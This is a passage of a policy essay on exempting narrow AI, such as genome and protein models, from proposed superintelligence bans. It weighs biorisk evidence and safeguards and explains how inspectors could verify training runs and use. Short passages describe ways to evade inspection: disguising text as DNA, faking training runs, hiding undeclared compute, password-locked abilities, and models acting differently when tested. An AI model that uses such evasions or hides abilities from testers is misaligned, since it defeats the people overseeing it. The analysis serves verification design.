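A lack of data is another obstacle. Genomes show what has survived in nature, but they aren't labelled with how ill the organism makes people or how easily it spreads. A model would need data from a great many experiments to learn these connections reliably, and no adequate dataset exists. The phage experiment does not refute this, because King and colleagues had thousands of related genomes and a simple test for success.

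The best-known trial also supports the sceptics. In 2024, RAND had 12 teams each spend 80 hours planning a hypothetical attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, while others had only the internet. According to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, the difference between the two groups' plans was not statistically significant.

With so few teams, though, RAND could have missed a moderate effect. The trial also tested planning, using models that are now very old. According to the same summary, OpenAI's o3, which is no longer a leading model, ranked in the 94th percentile among expert virologists. The gap between AI and a specialist adviser has clearly narrowed since the trial, although answering expert questions is not the same as doing laboratory work.

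Automation could weaken the skill barrier further. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, describes biological tools as components of increasingly automated workflows. Robots could reduce the need for hands-on skill, though materials and equipment would still be necessary.

The sceptical case mostly concerns beginners, which weakens it as an argument for exempting narrow tools. A state programme already employs people who can do the laboratory work, and Sandbrink expects design tools to help such people most. A trial with untrained volunteers and chatbots can't measure how much those tools would help experts. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which makes the sceptical case, also recommends paying more attention to models built specifically for biology.

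The evidence therefore supports concern about a few tools when used by skilled people, but not the claim that anyone with a laptop can now cause a pandemic.

### How strong are the safeguards?

Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. For Evo 2, the Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants, so the model learned much less about them. This takes little work and doesn't depend on users behaving well. But people with the weights can train a model further, and BABL AI's *AI Report Warns Falling Barriers Could Put Bioterrorism Within Reach* states that users have already got around the safeguards in Evo. Leaving data out also makes a model less useful for legitimate research on the diseases that matter most to people.

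Controlling access to AI biodesign tools would keep more of their benefit than banning them. In *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, distinguishes safeguards inside a tool from control over who may use it. Under NTI's later framework for managed access, developers assess a tool's risk, offer different levels of access and check that users are legitimate. A vaccine laboratory might get the full tool, while an anonymous visitor might get a limited version.

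People can already download most of the red-rated tools in the index, so managed access comes too late for them. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* reports that King and colleagues' adapted phage models are also free to download. Releasing these models is easier to defend than releasing a red-rated tool, because they design phages, but it illustrates how strongly biologists favour openness. A survey of 375 biological AI tools found safeguards of any kind in only 3%.

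DNA screening is the most promising of the three safeguards because it applies to whatever somebody wants to make, whether the design came from an open-source tool, an old model that a ban leaves in use, or no AI at all. It is also the only one with a measured success rate, although the 97% figure comes from a test and not from daily use.

Screening of DNA orders still has gaps. Sandbrink noted in 2023 that companies screened voluntarily, and recommended that the law require all of them to do so. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA in-house, so no outside company checks what they make. *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), in the chemical engineering magazine CEP, mentions a 2023 US executive order that encouraged the makers of these machines to screen their customers. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

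In August 2026, RAND proposed nine measures that would work together. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that they include protecting biological tools and datasets, making it harder to get materials, detecting attacks early, and preparing public health systems well enough to deter attackers. Some of the tools and datasets RAND wants to protect are also behind recent medical advances that campaigners for a ban promise to preserve.

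### Limits and bans that cover biological models

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI contained the best-known compute threshold for biology. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but it did not ban them. The protein model ESM3 used about 11 times the compute of the lower threshold, and the genome model Evo 2, which came out after Trump revoked the order, used 22 times as much.

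The administration that revoked the order warned in its 2025 AI Action Plan that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens", according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. But no federal law has restored a lower limit for biology. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, defines advanced AI by a general limit of 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket, though the energy secretary could change the definition by rule if Congress approved. Evo 2 used about 2% of that number of operations, so it would fall below the general limit.

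| Rule | A new model the size of Evo 2 | A small specialised tool (10^21 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, now revoked | Developer must report it | No duty |
| S. 2938 | Below the general limit | Below the general limit |
| MIRI agreement | Banned without a carve-out | Free |
| S. 5493 | Outside the pause, but illegal if it can uplift weapons design | Same |

A lower limit makes sense if larger biological models are more dangerous. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says that compute strongly predicts what chatbots can do, but that how well it predicts the abilities of biological tools is an open question. Zakaria adds that developers can build many of these tools with modest compute. A limit of 10^23 would cover the largest genome models but might miss a small tool with one very dangerous ability.

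King and colleagues' phage models are a good example. They had about 7 billion parameters, and 15,000 genomes of roughly 5,000 letters each come to 75 million letters. By the usual rule of thumb, one pass through those data takes

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (7.5 × 10^7) ≈ 3 × 10^18 FLOP

The extra training used about one three-thousandth of the compute at which MIRI's agreement begins to require approval. It turned a model that could not reproduce the original phage into one that could design new phages, but it was too small to reach any plausible compute limit.

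The 2023 order's wording, "mainly on biological sequence data", would also have left out hybrid models. Google's C2S-Scale is one of the more capable biological models, but it began as a general language model, so most of its training data was ordinary text. It would have counted as a general model under the order and fallen far below the general limit.

#### The weapons trait in S. 5493

Under the weapons trait in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a tool that can "uplift" the design of a weapon is not exempt just because it is small or narrow.

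Because this trait refers to "design", a tool could have it by helping to design a weapon that nobody has the skill to make. The sceptics' main argument, that people who have a dangerous design still can't make it, would therefore be no defence. The press accounts also don't specify how much help counts as uplift, or whether the comparison is with an expert, a beginner or a search engine. Much ordinary biology software would qualify if the comparison were with a beginner working alone.

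If a court applied the trait to the red tools in the index, the vaccine researchers who use them could be guilty of possessing a banned system. Developers might be able to keep a chatbot legal by training it to refuse certain requests. But if a tool's purpose is to predict how a virus might escape immunity, removing that dangerous capability would leave it with little use.

The bill therefore treats these tools more harshly than the evidence justifies, while the plans that exempt them by breadth or size are too lenient. Aguirre's test would permit even the worst tool in the index because the tool isn't very general, and MIRI's would permit it if the developer used little enough compute. Neither plan was meant to prevent biological attacks, but a reader who hears that "safe, narrow AI" will stay legal could easily assume that somebody has checked its safety.

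### Testing danger separately from narrowness

A regulator can decide whether a system is narrow by looking at the range of tasks it can do. To judge its danger, the regulator has to ask what the system would let a person do that they couldn't do otherwise, and how much skill and equipment they would still need. A weather model is mostly harmless, but it is as narrow as a red-rated biological tool, so no better definition of narrow AI would separate the two.

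Think Tank Weekly describes a RAND proposal from February 2026 to assess the danger of AI-enabled biological designs directly, by scoring the severity of the possible harm and the skill someone would need. Scoring skill accounts for the sceptics' point that laboratory skill is a barrier, without assuming that the barrier will last.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, has also moved towards regulating AI systems by how dangerous they are. Its proposed *AI Threat Prevention Act*, dated 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing, before use or deployment, of AI systems that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It would ban the most dangerous systems outright. Such a law could cover a narrow tool even if the tool was not a step towards superintelligence.

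Testing every biological tool this thoroughly would waste effort, and many small academic groups could not afford it. A short initial assessment could clear most tools and leave a few for specialists, much as the index narrowed 1,131 tools to 57 and then to 13. RAND plans a calculator that developers could use to estimate their own tool's risk, but stresses that the result would not certify the tool as safe.

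Drafters of a superintelligence ban could deal with the problem by adding one sentence that keeps exempt narrow AI systems subject to biosecurity law. For red-rated tools that people have already downloaded, mandatory DNA screening would probably prevent more harm than any change in the tools' legal status.

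## Can inspectors check that an exempted system is still narrow?

A developer could get an exemption for a protein model and later train it on ordinary text, or run a chatbot under its name. To confirm that the model still qualifies, an inspector would have to find out what data it was trained on, what it can do, whether anyone has altered it since the exemption, and what people use it for.

Under MIRI's proposed agreement, a training run below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval, so a small medical model would be legal whether or not it was narrow. Narrowness would matter only for larger models, especially those that need an exemption because of their size, such as a successor to the genome model Evo 2.

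### Checking a declared training run

Article IV of MIRI's agreement sets out a fairly detailed procedure for monitored training runs. Before a run starts, the developer gives the agency all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. Agency staff examine the data under supervision, with a log of what they open, and may not take data or storage devices out of the building. The agency approves a set of small changes in advance, and the developer reports any that it makes. The agency can also ask for checkpoints (copies of the weights from partway through training) and can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

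Inspectors would compare the code with a whitelist of approved techniques. Scher and colleagues want this partly to catch forbidden research, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that somebody had been doing it. The whitelist is much less useful for showing that a model is narrow, because any practical list would presumably include the transformer, which developers use for proteins as well as English. Inspectors have to look at the data to tell a biology model from a chatbot.

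It should be fairly easy for inspectors to check that a genome model is still narrow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing the training data's statistics with what inspectors would expect, tracing samples back to a public dataset, or having another AI model look for anything odd. If an engineer disguised English as DNA by replacing each character with four DNA letters, the data would contain repeating patterns that real genomes don't have. More thorough scrambling would hide the patterns, but the model couldn't learn much from scrambled text unless the training code decoded it first, and inspectors would have that code.

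Data checks help less with hybrids such as C2S-Scale, Google's single-cell model, because their training data legitimately include ordinary language. Inspectors could confirm what such a model was trained on and still not know whether to call it narrow.

Nobody can read trillions of tokens, but inspectors can take a sample. If a fraction p of the records breaks the rules and an inspector checks k records at random, the chance of finding at least one bad record is

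1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks of data-centre traffic logs would have a 96% chance of exposing misreporting even if only one record in a thousand was false. The same arithmetic applies to training data. If a tenth of a genome dataset were English, 44 checks would have a 99% chance of finding some of it. If only one part in a million were English, an inspector would need about three million checks for a 95% chance.

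#### Linking the data to the weights

A clean dataset doesn't show that a model is narrow if the developer trained it on something else. Article VII of MIRI's agreement therefore lists rerunning declared work as a possible check. Repeating a whole training run would take about as much computing as the original, so Baker and colleagues describe a way to repeat only part of it. The inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, starts from the earlier one, trains on the data the developer says came next, and sees whether the result matches the later one.

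A dishonest developer could write a training program that ignores the data and copies in weights prepared elsewhere. To prevent this, inspectors could insist that every training step has the form

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ), where gᵢ = ∇L(f(Xᵢ; Wᵢ))

Here W is the set of weights, X is a batch of data, f is the model and L measures its error. The gradient g shows how small changes to the weights would change the error. The function u turns the gradients into an update, and it has to be simple, which makes it hard to hide a finished model in it. Inspectors could then concentrate on the code that computes the model's predictions, because that is where developers still have the most freedom.

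Inspectors could also require random starting weights and a random data order, because some ways of faking a run depend on a carefully chosen sequence. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates new training data as it learns. Chips introduce small random differences, so even an honest rerun may not match exactly, and inspectors would have to allow a margin. Baker and colleagues cite 2023 experiments that support some of these defences, but describe the tests as limited and accept that someone could invent a new attack.

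#### Asking the people involved

Article IX of MIRI's agreement adds checks on researchers. American and Chinese officials could interview them, monitor where former AI researchers now work, and place permanent auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. A large medical AI laboratory might well be one of those organisations.

Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people do frontier AI research. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But widening a narrow model takes much less specialised skill than inventing a better training method, and they put the number of people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions or tens of millions. Whistleblowers would help most with large projects. Baker and colleagues point out that the success of whistleblower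 programmes depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are. One or two people might be enough to retrain a protein model.

### What engineers have built so far

Most of the technical equipment for these checks does not exist yet.

| Method | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning parts of a training run | Limited experiments | Confidence that it would defeat new attacks |
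| Testing a model without seeing its weights | A pilot by the UK's AI Security Institute with Anthropic and OpenMined | Chips secure enough to resist a hostile state |
| Recording all traffic in and out of a data centre | A detailed design from 2026 | A working device |
| Working out what a cluster did from the traffic between its chips | Proposals | A reliable method of analysis |
| A neutral data centre that rival states both trust | Proposals | Proof that anyone can build and secure one |

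*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but probably could after a few years of serious effort. It estimates that a crash programme for a small number of important data centres might take about a year, and a broader, more robust system one to three years.

Their plan relies on the neutral data centre. While a developer's computers run, they or the network equipment around them produce cryptographic commitments, which are short strings calculated from the code, data and weights. The developer later sends the full files to the neutral site, where a program checks that they match the strings and runs the inspectors' tests. Only the results leave the site. If the developer sent a different dataset, the program would detect it because its string wouldn't match.

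Cankaya and colleagues propose a device to produce such strings from everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Passive splitters in the optical cables would let the developer see exactly what the inspectors receive, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A government could afford to try this soon, and would learn much more from a trial than from another design.

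In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to reveal secrets. That seems plausible for large AI developers, but much of this research is a poor fit for exempted scientific models. Baker and colleagues study only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. At the speed MIRI's drafters assume, 2,000 H100 chips would perform about 10^25 FLOP in two months, and would finish training a model the size of Evo 2 in 13 days.

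Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their methods wouldn't necessarily cover small models, which they say are typically narrow. They see some benefit in this because it limits government intrusion. Inspectors could use the same equipment on smaller training runs, but a small violation is easier to mistake for measurement error. Even for the largest models, Baker and colleagues would expect to verify a rule that applies to 90% of the training data, but not necessarily one that applies to all of it.

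### Tests can reveal an ability but can't rule it out

If a tester gets a supposed protein model to write a working computer program, the model isn't narrow. If the tester fails, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may have asked in the wrong way. Harack and colleagues describe this as an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can easily prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it may struggle to show convincingly that it lacks one.

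More testing helps only up to a point. Suppose a model fails all of 1,000 tasks that a tester has chosen at random from outside its field. The tester can be 95% confident that the model's true success rate on such tasks is below about 0.3%, since a higher rate would probably have produced at least one success. But the result applies only to similar tasks and prompts. Scher and colleagues note that someone might discover a new prompting method that makes an old model much better at something important. A developer could also lock an ability behind a password, so that the model uses it only when the prompt contains a particular string, which 1,000 random tasks would almost certainly not include.

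Models may also behave differently when they can tell that somebody is testing them.

Inspectors want to keep their test questions secret so that a developer can't train a model to fail the ones that would reveal broader abilities. The developer may fear that a foreign government will use the questions to extract trade secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest having the test program output very little, perhaps only "pass" or "fail". This protects the developer quite well, but it makes the result harder for outsiders to question.

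*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) avoids some of these difficulties by using training compute as a proxy. It suggests that an ideal agreement might allow a system only after international approval of a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe. But it concludes that AI safety is too poorly understood to discuss such a rule in detail.

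For models of proteins or DNA, the training data are better evidence of narrowness than tests are. If inspectors can confirm that a model was trained only on protein sequences, they can be fairly sure that it can't draft a contract. They could then use tests to look for mistakes in the training record. Inspectors can't rule out abilities this way for an exempted language model, because its training data cover nearly every subject.

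Article XIII of MIRI's agreement lets the agency test models from declared training runs, including for dangerous abilities in particular fields. The stated purpose of the tests is to decide whether the agreement's limits need revising. A drafter who wanted to protect an exemption for narrow AI would need to add that a system can lose the exemption if it fails a test.

### Has anyone altered the model?

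Checking whether a system's weights have changed is the easiest part of an inspection. An inspector can calculate a short string, called a hash, from the approved weights and compare it with the hash of the weights in use. Changing even one weight will almost certainly change the hash. But the comparison works only for copies the inspector can access, and a mismatch doesn't show whether the developer fixed a harmless fault or taught the model a new subject.

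MIRI's agreement would also let people alter models quite heavily without telling anyone. It requires no approval for further training that uses up to 10^22 FLOP, which is enough to train a model the size of Evo 2 on about 42 billion more tokens. This is probably too little data to make a good chatbot, but it is over 500 times as much as King and colleagues needed to adapt their genome models to design new phages.

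Alterations would matter less if developers could remove an ability so thoroughly that further training didn't restore it. The sponsors of S. 5493 also need such a method, because they want a government department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. One option is to filter the relevant material out of the training data, as the Arc Institute did for Evo 2.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested data filtering by removing text related to biological threats from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, and their unrelated abilities did not noticeably suffer. However, they could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so filtering alone would not be enough for a model with access to a search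 engine.

This is encouraging evidence against casual tampering. It is weaker evidence against someone with the hardware that MIRI's agreement leaves unmonitored. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

The 16 permitted chips could do this in about 13 minutes at the drafters' assumed speed. In a week they could do roughly 800 times as much, and the experiment doesn't show whether the protection would last that long.

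Filtering would probably work less well for hacking than for biology. Much of the danger in biology comes from specific facts, which developers can leave out, while hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which they want to keep. Even if inspectors correctly certified that a developer had removed all material about cyberattacks, the model might still be able to hack.

### What are people using it for?

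Inspectors hardly need to check how a truly narrow and harmless model is used. A weather model, for example, forecasts the weather whoever runs it. Use matters when a law permits a general model for a particular purpose, such as summarising patients' notes, or lets people keep running old models but not use them for AI research.

Inspectors can recognise training partly from outside the computers. With the algorithms of 2025, chips that train a large model together have to exchange data much faster than chips that only run one. Article VII of MIRI's agreement would let the agency require slow connections between chips, so that the chips could run models for users but couldn't practically train a large one.

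No choice of cable can separate permitted from forbidden inference, because the model does the same kinds of arithmetic whether it summarises a patient's notes or improves a training algorithm. Only the content differs, so a person or another AI has to read the requests and answers. AI companies already scan requests for signs that users want to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how comprehensive this monitoring is. They expect inference to become harder, and perhaps impossible, to monitor as models become more capable.

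Inspectors couldn't always tell from the text either, because a request to make a statistics program run faster could come from a hospital or a secret AI project. They would need to know how the user's tasks fit together, but patients and companies would want them to see as little as possible.

#### Accounting for the chips' time

Inspectors could avoid reading most of the text by checking that declared work accounts for all the chips' time. Baker and colleagues give a formula for this:

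chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. It can range from below 1% to around 90%, and inspectors can't read it directly from a power meter.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. At the 40% utilisation inspectors assume, the company's declared work would take exactly the whole month. If the company has secretly reached 50%, that work takes only 576,000 chip-hours. The company could use the remaining fifth of the month for about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP of undeclared training, 26 times the amount that needs approval.

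Baker and colleagues recommend assuming high utilisation to prevent this, but honest but inefficient operators would then seem to have unexplained spare time. University laboratories, which can't always afford engineers to speed up their code, might attract more suspicion than a well-run secret project.

Better records would expose false declarations but wouldn't show whether honestly declared work is allowed, a problem Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave to others. Their device could help prove that a hospital's model received certain requests and gave certain answers, but an official would still have to decide whether those requests counted as medicine.

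Under MIRI's draft, an operator must switch off a set of chips if the agency can't get enough assurance about them. But the draft also allows less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. That concession may be necessary to get governments to sign, although those are the sites that rival governments would most like to inspect.

### Uranium is easier to account for

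The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, is the usual model for AI inspections. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through its methods one by one for ideas that AI inspectors could use. Its basic method is bookkeeping:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

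Inspectors weigh and sample the material to check the operator's figures. If any difference is clearly larger than the measurement error, some of the material may be missing.

AI chips suit this method fairly well because they are physical objects with serial numbers and few companies can make them. MIRI's agreement would require a register of every large cluster and advance notice when anyone moves chips. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and uses over 23,000 seals, so large-scale continuous monitoring has a precedent.

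The comparison with nuclear inspections fails for the models themselves. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Counting chips doesn't reveal whether they were used for forbidden work over the past month. An instrument can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but no instrument can measure how general an AI system is. This is another reason to base exemptions on things inspectors can record, such as training data, rather than on a system's purpose.

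The Biological Weapons Convention is probably a closer precedent for cases where a system's purpose does matter. The same laboratory can study a pathogen to make a vaccine or a weapon, and inspectors can't tell which by counting its equipment. Harack and colleagues explain that the convention has no formal verification system partly because inspectors would have had to look closely at civilian biotechnology, including its trade secrets. States accepted the treaty anyway, in part because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Supporters of a superintelligence ban can't make the same assumption, since they believe a single successful violation could kill everyone.

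## Should permitted AI be exempted by category or licensed case by case?

Drafters of a ban can write a categorical exemption, which permits every system of a described kind without individual approval. They can instead require a case-by-case licence, which an authority grants to one named system or training run after reviewing it.

A categorical exemption can let in dangerous systems that fit its wording. If a treaty exempted "medical AI", a company could train a huge language model on all the data it could find and call it a doctor's assistant. Tighter wording would help, but drafters have to choose it before anyone has built the systems it will cover. A licensing authority can examine the actual system, but it makes developers of harmless systems wait, and its decisions depend on who runs it. It might lack experts, be too close to large companies, or be under pressure from a government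 that wants to hold back a rival.

For any given kind of system, individual review is worthwhile roughly when

p × q × D > c

Here p is the chance that a system is dangerous, q the chance that reviewers would notice, D the damage it would do, and c the average cost of a review, including benefits lost to delays and mistaken refusals. If one model in 10,000 is dangerous and reviewers would catch half of those, the damage has to exceed 20,000 times the cost of a review for reviews to be worthwhile. At $1 million per review, that is $20 billion. A bad weather model is unlikely to do that much damage, but a pandemic could do far more.

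Nobody knows p for systems that don't exist yet, and q may be low when reviewers must decide before they have a model to test.

### MIRI's carve-outs

Article IV(4) of MIRI's drafts combines the two designs. It lets the treaty's agency authorise "specific carveouts" for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, or for anything else its Director-General considers safe. Each carve-out covers a category of activity, but the agency must approve it first. A carve-out can allow training runs above the threshold for the ban under the agency's oversight, or create a presumption that the agency will approve runs in the monitored band below that threshold.

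A limit on training may need to exempt safety evaluations, because testers sometimes have to train a model, for example to check whether further training would restore a dangerous ability that its developer removed. But the exemption would be easy to abuse, since a company could describe much ordinary research on larger models as a test of what those models can do.

The two drafts give the decision to different bodies. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, a carve-out needs a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, which has five permanent members and ten elected ones. If all 15 vote, any six can block it, but no country has a veto. In the later agreement, by Scher and colleagues, a technical body grants the carve-out, but the United States and China, initially the only members of the council, can each veto the decision.

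The later procedure should be faster, because a carve-out stands unless one of two governments objects, whereas the earlier draft needs ten governments to approve it. But it also lets each of the two largest AI powers block carve-outs that would help the other's industries. The United States could veto a carve-out for self-driving vehicles because it would help Chinese carmakers, and Article IV(4) doesn't require it to give a reason. The council can also admit new members, each with a veto, so carve-outs could become harder to get as the coalition grows.

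Article IV(4) doesn't specify what the Director-General must find before calling an activity safe, how long an exemption lasts or how the agency could withdraw one. Annexes would be a good place for these details, since the drafters already leave many others to them.

Both drafts also leave a gap for developers who adapt old models. They mention carve-outs for runs above the main training limit, but not for runs above the separate, lower limit on further training of existing models. If a group of hospitals used 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train an old language model on patients' records, they would break only the lower limit. The general wording on medical technology probably covers this case, but a line settling it would be easy to add.

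#### When the agency doesn't reply

The earlier draft's rule that 30 days of silence counts as approval in the monitored band gives applicants limited protection. The agency can give notice that it needs more time as often as it likes, so the rule would help if officials forgot an application but not if they were stalling it. Parties may appeal against excessive delays, but the parties are governments, so a university would have to persuade its own government to complain.

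Under the later agreement, silence does not count as approval, because American and Chinese inspectors have to sign before training starts. This makes the presumption of approval rather puzzling, since it concerns approval from the technical body and nothing in Article IV obliges the inspectors to follow it. A developer of medical software could have a carve-out and a presumption in its favour, and still be unable to start training because one of the two inspectors had not signed.

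Approval by silence would let a developer through if the agency were overwhelmed with applications, which somebody could cause on purpose. But requiring a signature lets a government stop a harmless project by doing nothing. For the middle band, the earlier draft's rule seems better as long as models of that size remain weak. Neither draft allows approval by silence for a run above the ban's threshold.

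### Charters, approvals and tiers

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) would license companies as well as systems. Stan reports that, after the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Roll Call, a developer would also need approval for its plans and then for the finished system. A charter makes some sense, because a regulator who trusts a company's security and record-keeping has less to check each time. But it suits companies that build many models, and a research institute that wanted to train one very large protein model might have to go through the same process as OpenAI.

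The pause would last until the department had staff and rules, and developers could not apply for licenses before then. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or Congress could by withholding money. There could also be lenient rules, rushed out by a president who liked AI.

Sanders and Casar try to make the licensor more competent by giving it a board of independent experts, though the board would only advise. They also want the department to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle". That would usefully supplement approval before release, since people may find new uses for a model long after its review.

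A charter would not help a developer whose system had a precursor characteristic, because the text quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) bans all such systems. Banning a category has the opposite flaw from exempting one, because it prohibits harmless systems that fit the wording. Press accounts mention no official who could exempt them.

A licensing body also needs the power to refuse approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts two AI companies' proposals on this point. Anthropic proposed testing modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block a deployment that failed or reverse it afterwards. Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluator could not block deployment. Such an evaluator can inform the public but can't run a licensing system for a ban.

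Aguirre's plan in *Keep the Future Human* increases the burden in steps. It sorts systems into five tiers, mainly by how many of his three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) they have in a strong form:

| Strong properties | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
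| Two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A guarantee of bounded risk and controllability |
| Any system above the compute caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The fourth tier is a ban in practice, because nobody can currently give the guarantee it requires. In the lower tiers, a classification mistake does much less harm than it would under a single cutoff. If an official found only one strong property in a system that had two, its developer would skip registration and perhaps an audit, but the system would still be subject to risk-based rules. Somebody still has to decide what counts as strong, though, and developers who decide for themselves will usually prefer the lower tier.

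### Letting providers classify themselves

The European Union's AI Act already lets companies decide whether their own systems qualify for an exemption. It classes AI as high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes choosing job applicants and assessing credit. The provider then has to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from these duties if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions. The first is that the system is intended to perform "a narrow procedural task", such as sorting incoming documents or spotting duplicate applications. The other three cover systems that improve finished human work, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or do preparatory work.

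"Preparatory" could be read broadly. A company might say that software that ranks 500 job applicants merely prepares the decision, even if the manager reads only the top 20. The Act addresses this by denying the exemption to any system that profiles people. This is a good example of how to fix a category by explicitly excluding an abuse that its wording would otherwise allow.

Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption. They must write down their reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can later ask for the reasons, overrule the provider's judgment, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the rules. This is much quicker than licensing each system, and it spares officials from reading thousands of applications for simple tools such as document sorters.

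Nobody can yet tell how well this works, because the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The European Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines with practical examples of systems that do and don't count as high-risk, so companies had to prepare without them. The Commission had proposed dropping the database entry for exempt systems to save paperwork, but negotiators kept it in the deal they reached in May. They were right to keep it, because a regulator can't question a company's judgement about a system it doesn't know exists.

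Even if the exemption turns out well, it would support self-classification in a superintelligence ban only for systems where mistakes can be corrected. When a provider wrongly exempts a hiring tool, the authorities can order changes and applicants can complain. Neither could do much about a system that had already escaped human control.

### Intended for one task, or unable to do others?

The EU's condition depends on what the provider intends. Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 draft bill, whose title abbreviates to "TRUMP AMERICA AI", uses a stricter test for chatbots. It doesn't count a service as a chatbot if its responses are limited to "contextualized replies" and it is "unable to respond on a range of topics outside of a narrow specified purpose".

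Most companies build their customer-service chatbots on general language models. A bank might instruct its chatbot to discuss only accounts and cards, and the chatbot would probably refuse to help with homework. But if a persistent customer could get it to write a poem, an exemption for AI that is unable to do other tasks arguably wouldn't cover it. An exemption based on intended use easily would. Inability is the better test for a ban because instructions are so easy to change, but testers can hardly prove that a language model is unable to do something.

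Blackburn's exemption also shows that narrowness can be the wrong reason to relax a rule. Developers of ordinary chatbots would have to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users and meet minimum safeguards set by the Federal Trade Commission. A chatbot limited to dieting might be exempt from both duties, although it could easily harm someone with an eating disorder. The stakes are lower than in a superintelligence ban, but the mistake is similar to exempting a dangerous virus model because it covers only viruses.

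### How the Chemical Weapons Convention permits by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, longer than any AI law. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless the chemical is meant for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore use chlorine that would be illegal in a bomb. The permitted purposes cover the whole civilian chemical industry, so *If Anyone Builds It* understates them when it describes the convention as having "some narrow exemptions".

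The convention regulates chemicals by purpose, but it also lists the most worrying ones in three schedules, based on how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. A country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, which include the nerve agent sarin, and a laboratory needs its government's approval to make more than 100 grams of them a year for research or medicine. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, but it is in Schedule 3 because manufacturers also use it to make plastics. A plant has to declare its phosgene production only above 30 tonnes a year. The treaty therefore permits most of industry by category and requires individual approval only for a short list of chemicals.

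This has worked fairly well. Scher and colleagues note that members declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them. But international investigators concluded that Syria's air force used chlorine and sarin after the country joined in 2013.

The Chemical Weapons Convention benefits from two features of chemistry that AI lacks. First, the quantity of a chemical is good evidence of its purpose, since no medical researcher needs a tonne of sarin. An AI developer needs only one copy of a model's weights, whether the purpose is good or bad. Second, a chemical plant is unlikely to make a stockpile of nerve agent by accident, while MIRI's drafters worry that somebody could create superintelligence without meaning to.

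Scher and colleagues observe that the wording of the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, doesn't stop anyone from making such a weapon accidentally. A ban on AI "designed to be superintelligent" would likewise not stop anyone from building superintelligence accidentally.

### One genome model under five regimes

Suppose a nonprofit laboratory wants to build a successor to Evo 2 that helps doctors interpret patients' mutations. It plans a model with 60 billion parameters and a training set of 14 trillion DNA letters. By the usual rule of thumb, the training takes

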